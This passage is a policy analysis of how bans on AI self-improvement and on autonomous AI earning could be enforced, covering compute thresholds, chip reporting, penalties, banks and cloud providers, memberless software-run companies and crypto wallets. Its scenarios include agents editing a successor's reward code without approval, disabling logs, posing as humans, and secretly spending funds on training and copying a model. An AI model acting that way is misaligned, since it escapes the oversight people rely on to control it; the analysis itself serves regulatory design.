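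A ban that relied only on a computing threshold would therefore do a poor job of preventing self-improvement. The threshold would be more useful as a checkpoint. Before starting any run above 10²⁵ operations, a company would have to show where each new method came from and who had approved it. Agents could still make many discoveries in small experiments, but the company couldn't use them in a frontier model without showing their origin and approval.

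An engineer could get round this by rewriting an agent's idea and claiming it as her own. But if she understands the idea well enough to defend it to an inspector, the law has achieved much of what its supporters want. An engineer who merely copied it should struggle to answer the inspector's questions.

### Hardware that reports its workload

Inspectors would rely less on a company's own logs if chips could limit and report their own use. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, describes several ways to do this. A chip could perform a fixed amount of work and then stop until a regulator renewed its permission. It could connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. Or it could produce cryptographic proof that a training run had used particular code, data and computing power.

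Aguirre thinks current chips already have the features needed for a first version, much as a phone can refuse software that its maker hasn't approved, but he proposes a more gradual timetable. Companies would first report good-faith estimates every quarter for models above 10²⁵ operations, and provide cryptographic proof later. He would also forbid any model above 10²⁷ operations, which would take 29,000 chips 1,000 days at the same speed per chip. He concedes that better algorithms might force governments to lower that limit, or make computing power a largely irrelevant measure.

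*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, identifies six largely independent ways for countries to check on each other. One uses security features inside chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to chips, and three depend on people, including whistleblower programmes. They think countries could eventually combine these to verify rules on large-scale AI, but say that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the devices. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the American government to speed up work on verification so that countries that distrust each other could make agreements.

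A treaty could start with interviews, site visits, sales records and reports from companies, because these require no new technology. Trustworthy monitoring devices would probably take years to develop, since each rival government would need to be confident that the other hadn't tampered with the design. New chip features wouldn't cover the millions of chips already in use unless inspectors fitted those with a separate device.

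Even perfect hardware could verify only part of what an inspector needs to know. A chip could prove that the 3.12 run used a particular piece of code for six hours, but not that a person wrote or understood the code. Hardware is therefore much better suited to enforcing a cap on computing than a rule about human approval, and a treaty against self-improvement would still need inspectors who could talk to engineers.

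### Whether penalties would deter

Tom's Guide reports that violations of the Sanders–Casar bill could bring prison sentences of up to 20 years, and that a company could lose its authorisation to operate, along with assets and intellectual property connected with the violation. Representative Khanna's planned bill would make it a crime for employees to disable safeguards, kill switches, containment systems or logging, according to *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026). AI companies would also need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

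Ordinary fines would do little to deter violations. If a company expects to gain $10 billion by breaking the ban and puts its chance of getting caught at one in ten, only a penalty above $100 billion would outweigh the gain. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Losing its authorisation could cost a leading company more than $100 billion, as could a law that dissolved it or excluded its owners from the industry. But executives may doubt that a government would close a business that hospitals and ministries depend on. They would be much more likely to believe a threat to block the company's next training run for six months, though that penalty would be smaller.

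Unlike a fine, a prison sentence can't be passed on to shareholders. A 20-year maximum would frighten most executives even if they thought they would probably get away with it. However, the US National Institute of Justice, summarising research on ordinary crime, concludes that the certainty of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. Spending more on inspectors may therefore deter more violations than adding ten years to the maximum sentence.

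Severe penalties can also encourage people to hide mistakes. A manager might discover on Monday that an agent spent the weekend changing its successor's reward code without approval. If she reports it, her company pays a $50 million fine. If she deletes the evidence, the company has a 20 per cent chance of being caught. The extra fine for concealment would have to exceed $200 million before reporting became cheaper on average. If prompt reporting cut the fine to $5 million, reporting would be cheaper even with no extra fine, because concealment would cost an average of $10 million.

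American aviation has a rule like this. Pilots who report a violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless they broke the rules deliberately or already have a recent violation on their record. An AI law would need similar exceptions. Otherwise, a company could let its agents work unsupervised all year and avoid penalties by reporting the violations every week.

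Khanna's logging offence addresses concealment more directly, since it punishes people for destroying the records an inspector needs. It has two weaknesses. Engineers sometimes turn off a log for ordinary reasons, such as a full disk, so the offence should require intent to hide something. As Stan describes it, the offence applies to employees, so nobody might be guilty if an agent switched off the logging by itself.

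Legislators could address both accidental and deliberate loss of records by making the company responsible for them, whoever lost them. If the company couldn't produce the history of a change, the regulator would treat the change as unapproved and keep it out of the next model. The company would then gain nothing by deleting records, and an engineer wouldn't go to prison for losing them by accident, such as when a disk fills up.

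## How a ban on earning could be enforced

A government could enforce a ban on autonomous earning by telling gatekeepers, such as banks, payment firms, company registries, exchanges and computing providers, whom to refuse. Inspectors could visit every company able to build a frontier model because there are only a few, but anyone with a laptop can put an agent in charge of a shop, and no regulator could read the logs of every small business that does so. Nearly all these shops need a bank account, a way to take card payments and rented servers, and they usually need a registered company too. An agent can't easily hold or use money without the gatekeepers that supply these things.

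Many gatekeepers already have to identify their customers, mainly to catch money launderers. But they ask who owns the money, and enforcing a ban on autonomous earning would require knowing who decides how to spend it.

### One shop, four checks

Suppose the owner of the online shop registers an American company, opens a bank account for it and gives the agent the password. The agent then takes payments, buys inventory and rents servers.

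| Step | Usual check today | Whom it identifies | What an AI rule could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | The bank verifies the company's main owners and a manager | The shop's owner | A declaration that an agent runs the account, and regular proof that she still supervises it |
| Taking card payments | The payment firm checks the business and a representative | The shop's owner | A separate login for the agent |
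| Buying stock | The supplier checks that the payment clears | Often nobody | A duty to refuse agents with no registered principal |
| Renting servers | The provider takes an email address and a card | Whoever holds the card | An identity check, and the owner's approval of the agent's own computing bills |

The bank's check is the strictest. A 2016 rule requires American banks and credit unions to verify the living people who own a company, according to America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN Streamlines Customer Due Diligence Requirements*. The rule covers anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of the company, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it. Until this year, banks had to repeat the check for every new account. Since February, they have had to do so only when a company first becomes a customer, when they have reason to doubt the earlier information, or when their own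 risk procedures call for it, according to Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026). A bank could therefore verify the shop's owner when she opens an account and never learn that she later handed over the password.

An AI-specific rule could require an agent's owner to confirm every 90 days that she has looked at its account. If she didn't answer, the bank would stop all outgoing payments, so an agent whose owner had died or lost interest could keep spending for at most 90 days. The confirmation could become a formality, like the engineer's 12-second approvals, but it would show that the agent still had an owner.

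It makes less sense for suppliers to check identity. Pearson suggests making people liable for the conduct of any unregistered agent they deal with, which would discourage such dealings. But a wholesaler selling $200 of mugs can't investigate every customer, and the bank has already checked the account the customer pays from.

Servers are a better place for a new check because an agent can't run without computing power. No general American law seems to require cloud companies to verify their customers. The Commerce Department proposed checks on foreign customers in January 2024 but doesn't appear to have finalized the rule. Pearson thinks checks on computing could work as long as a few large firms own most of the computing power for rent. Such checks would miss an agent running a freely available model on its owner's own machine, and small providers abroad might ignore them.

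### Logins for agents

Payment firms began building separate logins for agents in 2025, mostly to prevent fraud. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced that September, a customer digitally signs a "mandate" stating what an agent may buy and on what conditions. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October, lets a merchant use a digital signature to check whether Visa recognises a visiting agent. When an agent pays from an ordinary card or account, the customer behind it has usually been identified.

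In May 2025, Coinbase, a digital-currency exchange, introduced x402, which lets a program pay a website in digital currency without first opening an account there. The payment proves that the sender controls a particular wallet, but who supplied the wallet determines whether anyone can link it to a person.

Even the systems that identify a person show only that she authorised the agent. A mandate to spend up to $5,000 a month on whatever the shop needs would be valid, and she might never look at it again. *How to Count AIs*, the 2026 article in which Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose the algorithmic corporation, uses the term "thin" identity for a link between each of an agent's actions and a human principal. With thin identity, a court would know whom to sue, but a regulator still wouldn't know whether that person was paying attention.

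An agent could also withhold its credential and pose as a human customer. Pearson mentions an experiment called AI Village in which agents tried to pass an online test meant to confirm that they were human. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan, whom Pearson quotes, would adapt a maritime rule that lets authorities stop a ship with no nationality. Providers could similarly refuse any agent that couldn't show a registration. This would work on agents that identify themselves as agents, but those posing as humans would have to get past the ordinary checks on people, which is harder at a bank than at a website.

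### A company with nobody in it

A law like Utah's keeps an AI system from owning property, but a company can own property and an agent can direct the company. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, argues that American law may already allow this with no human left inside. Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, relies on the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible type of company whose owners are called members. His method has four steps:

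1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement, the LLC's private rulebook, under which the company does whatever a given piece of software decides.
3. She transfers the software and its equipment to the company.
4. She resigns, leaving a company with no members.

The company can own property, sign contracts and sue, and the software controls when it does these things, even though the software still isn't a legal person.

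The lawyer Matt Scherer objects to the last step. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so Scherer thinks a company with no members stops being an LLC. Bayern replies that a definition can't override the rest of the statute, which lets a company survive for a while after its last member leaves. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, reports that New York allows 180 days, or another period set in the operating agreement. It reports that most German scholars also accept a memberless company, but only for a transitional period before it dissolves.

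Bayern's reading of the wording is plausible, but a provision that gives people time to find a new member doesn't look like permission to go without one forever, and a judge could easily rule that it isn't. Bayern accepts that a state could sue to dissolve a company with no members and that legislatures could close the gap.

He also describes versions that don't need an empty company. Two LLCs could each be the other's only member. Or a company could have 1,000 members who barely know each other and require 990 of them to agree before anything changes. If 20 of them have promised always to vote no, at most 980 can agree, so the software stays in charge. Such arrangements need to be legal in only one state, because other states generally apply the law of the state where a company is registered. A founder could also lie about who the members are, and outsiders might not find out because operating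 agreements are private.

Bayern's methods are unnecessary if the agent's owner is happy to leave it alone. But he points out that an ordinary sole owner can rewrite the rules and take the profits whenever she likes. His methods matter when the founder wants to prevent anyone, including herself, from doing so.

### How dangerous would such companies be?

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, takes Bayern's method seriously and is alarmed by it. He uses the term "algorithmic entity" for a legal entity that no human controls. A company would give an algorithm a name to trade under, so people could deal with it for years without knowing it was an algorithm. Like Harari, he worries that nobody could imprison such an entity, and he expects these entities to be most successful in crime. They might also fund campaigns against laws that would restrict them.

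LoPucki thinks governments would struggle to stop this because they compete to sell company registrations. A company can register in one place and do business almost anywhere, so it can choose whichever government asks for the least information. He cites an experiment in which the political scientist J. C. Sharman approached 54 firms that set up companies for clients. Seventeen were willing to set one up without independent proof of his identity. Sharman then opened an online account with one of America's five largest banks, using a scan of a driving licence that showed an old address.

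That was before the 2016 rule on company accounts, so it may be harder now. A more general reply to LoPucki is that, although competition between registries weakens the rules they enforce, the shop's bank can demand a living owner wherever the company is registered. If the company refuses, it will have trouble taking payments from customers. Human criminals can also do most of what LoPucki fears from anonymous companies, and they are so far much better at running businesses than agents are. And a court can freeze a company's assets, which may make a company easier to deal with than an agent that has only a wallet.

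LoPucki thought four legal changes would be necessary: limits on how developers program advanced AI, a ban on algorithms controlling companies, disclosure of every company's human owners, and international tracing of money in real time. For disclosure to work, officials would have to check identity documents with whoever issued them, rather than just accept a name on a form. He doubted any of this would happen soon enough.

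### Who owns the company?

LoPucki quoted an estimate that gave an earlier American disclosure bill a 1 per cent chance of passing. Congress did pass a similar law in January 2021, the Corporate Transparency Act, which was meant to give the Treasury a private database of company owners. Companies had to start reporting in 2024. But on 11 August 2026 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) permanently exempted American companies and said it would delete the information that American owners had already filed. Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States still have to report their foreign owners. LoPucki was wrong about Congress, but the exemption leaves American companies much as he expected.

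The Corporate Transparency Act remains in force, and a federal appeals court upheld it in December 2025, though the challengers have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* notes that a future administration could bring back the reporting duty. Unless that happens, the bank may be the only place that has the shop owner's name on file, and an investigator would first have to find out which bank that is.

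The European Union requires every member state to keep a register of companies' beneficial owners. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) describes a beneficial owner as a person who has at least 25 per cent of the shares, votes or other ownership interests, or who controls the company in some other way. The registers are no longer open to everyone. Police, tax authorities, banks and people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists, can use them, according to Mondaq's *AMLD6 And Beneficial Ownership Central Registers*. Member states had until 10 July 2026 to adopt the new access rules. On 25 September the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 of them, including France and Germany, for missing deadlines or failing to report what they had done, according to Abbott Pugh's *Two months on* (2026). The EU also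 plans to link national registers of accounts, so that authorities in one country can find bank and digital-currency accounts in another.

These rules are meant to identify the human who controls a company, on the assumption that there always is one. Mondaq's *Malta’s Beneficial Ownership Regime After Legal Notice 184 Of 2026* explains that a company in Malta now has to look beyond its shareholders for any person who controls it by other means. If it can't identify an owner, it lists a senior manager instead. An agent isn't a person, so a company run by an agent could truthfully list a human who never made a decision. In Bayern's company with 1,000 equal members, each would own 0.1 per cent, far below the 25 per cent test.

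A stricter rule could require registries to trace a company's ownership to living people, and to refuse to register two companies whose only owners were each other. It could also require a living director with the power to overrule the agent and stop its payments. An official could test whether the director had that power by asking them to freeze the company's account within a day. Directors would fail if they lacked access to the account or didn't know it existed.

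Tracing would deal with most of Bayern's arrangements, but not with an ordinary owner who has the legal power to intervene and doesn't bother to, because her name would be correct on every form.

### Wallets, borrowed names and what money buys

A program can hold digital currency with a secret key, so it doesn't need a bank, which could refuse or freeze its account. Investigators can sometimes trace such money, but tracing has a poor record even with human criminals. Pearson cites a 2011 United Nations report that found authorities seized less than 1 per cent of laundered criminal proceeds.

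The agent still has to spend the money. Exchanges that turn digital currency into dollars are gatekeepers too, and many already check their customers' identities. Pearson adds that the people who sell what an agent needs most, such as hardware and electricity, generally want ordinary money. An agent with a secret fortune may be unable to buy a building or enforce a contract. But to pay for a small server, it needs only one provider that accepts digital currency and doesn't check identities.

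An AI system could also pay a person to open an account for it. Identity checks would find a real person, but she would only be pretending to control the money. A law could make it a crime to knowingly lend one's name this way, and she would be easy to find because her name would be on the account. Pearson points out that she might have little money of her own, so a victim who sued her could recover almost nothing.

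What a court can recover depends on what the agent has bought. A court can seize and sell goods in a warehouse. Maritime law lets courts do this to a ship even if nobody knows who owns it, and Rajagopalan suggests this as a precedent for AI agents. If the agent has hired a freelancer, she can stop working once the authorities contact her, and she may have useful emails.

Computing is harder to get back. Suppose the shop agent pays $3,000 in advance for six months of server time and the authorities find it after two months. They can cancel the remaining $2,000 worth, but they can't recover the computing it has already used. If the agent used that time to train another model and copied it elsewhere, shutting down the server won't remove the copy. A limit on paying for computing in advance would therefore be more effective than a power to seize the money later.

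### Three rules compared

Legislators could forbid AI systems to own anything, forbid people to let an AI system control funds, or make the person or company an AI system acts for pay for any harm the system causes.

| Rule | What the authorities must prove | Whom they can penalise |
|---|---|---|
| An AI may not own property | That no person or company owns it | Nobody, though a court could take the property |
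| A person may not let an AI control funds | That the agent chose how to spend money and nobody reviewed it in time | The principal, and any gatekeeper that knowingly helped |
| The principal pays for the harm | That the agent caused harm and was acting for her | The principal, as far as her money goes |

Suppose the shop agent saves $18,000 over six months and spends it on training a model while its owner isn't monitoring it. A ban on AI ownership would not prevent this, because the money was legally hers. Under a liability rule, she would owe nothing unless someone was harmed. Only a ban on letting the agent control funds would apply before any harm was done.

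Violations of that ban are also the hardest of the three to prove. Bank records showing 900 payments by the agent and no logins by the owner would help a great deal, but an owner could log in every Friday without reading anything. A broad ban would also cover many harmless businesses. Limiting it to computing and hiring would spare most of them.

If one of the shop's heaters burns down a house, strict liability is much easier to apply. The victim doesn't have to show who chose the heaters or whether anybody reviewed the order. But if the fire does $2 million of damage and the owner has $50,000, the victim still won't recover most of the loss. Compulsory insurance would help, as it does with cars, and an insurer would have its own reasons to ask whether anyone was watching the agent.

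Neither rule works on an agent that has no principal. A ban on ownership does help in that case, because the agent has no right to the money. A bank could freeze the account, and a court could give the balance to anyone the agent had harmed, without finding a person to blame. If the money is in a wallet whose key only the agent holds, neither is possible.
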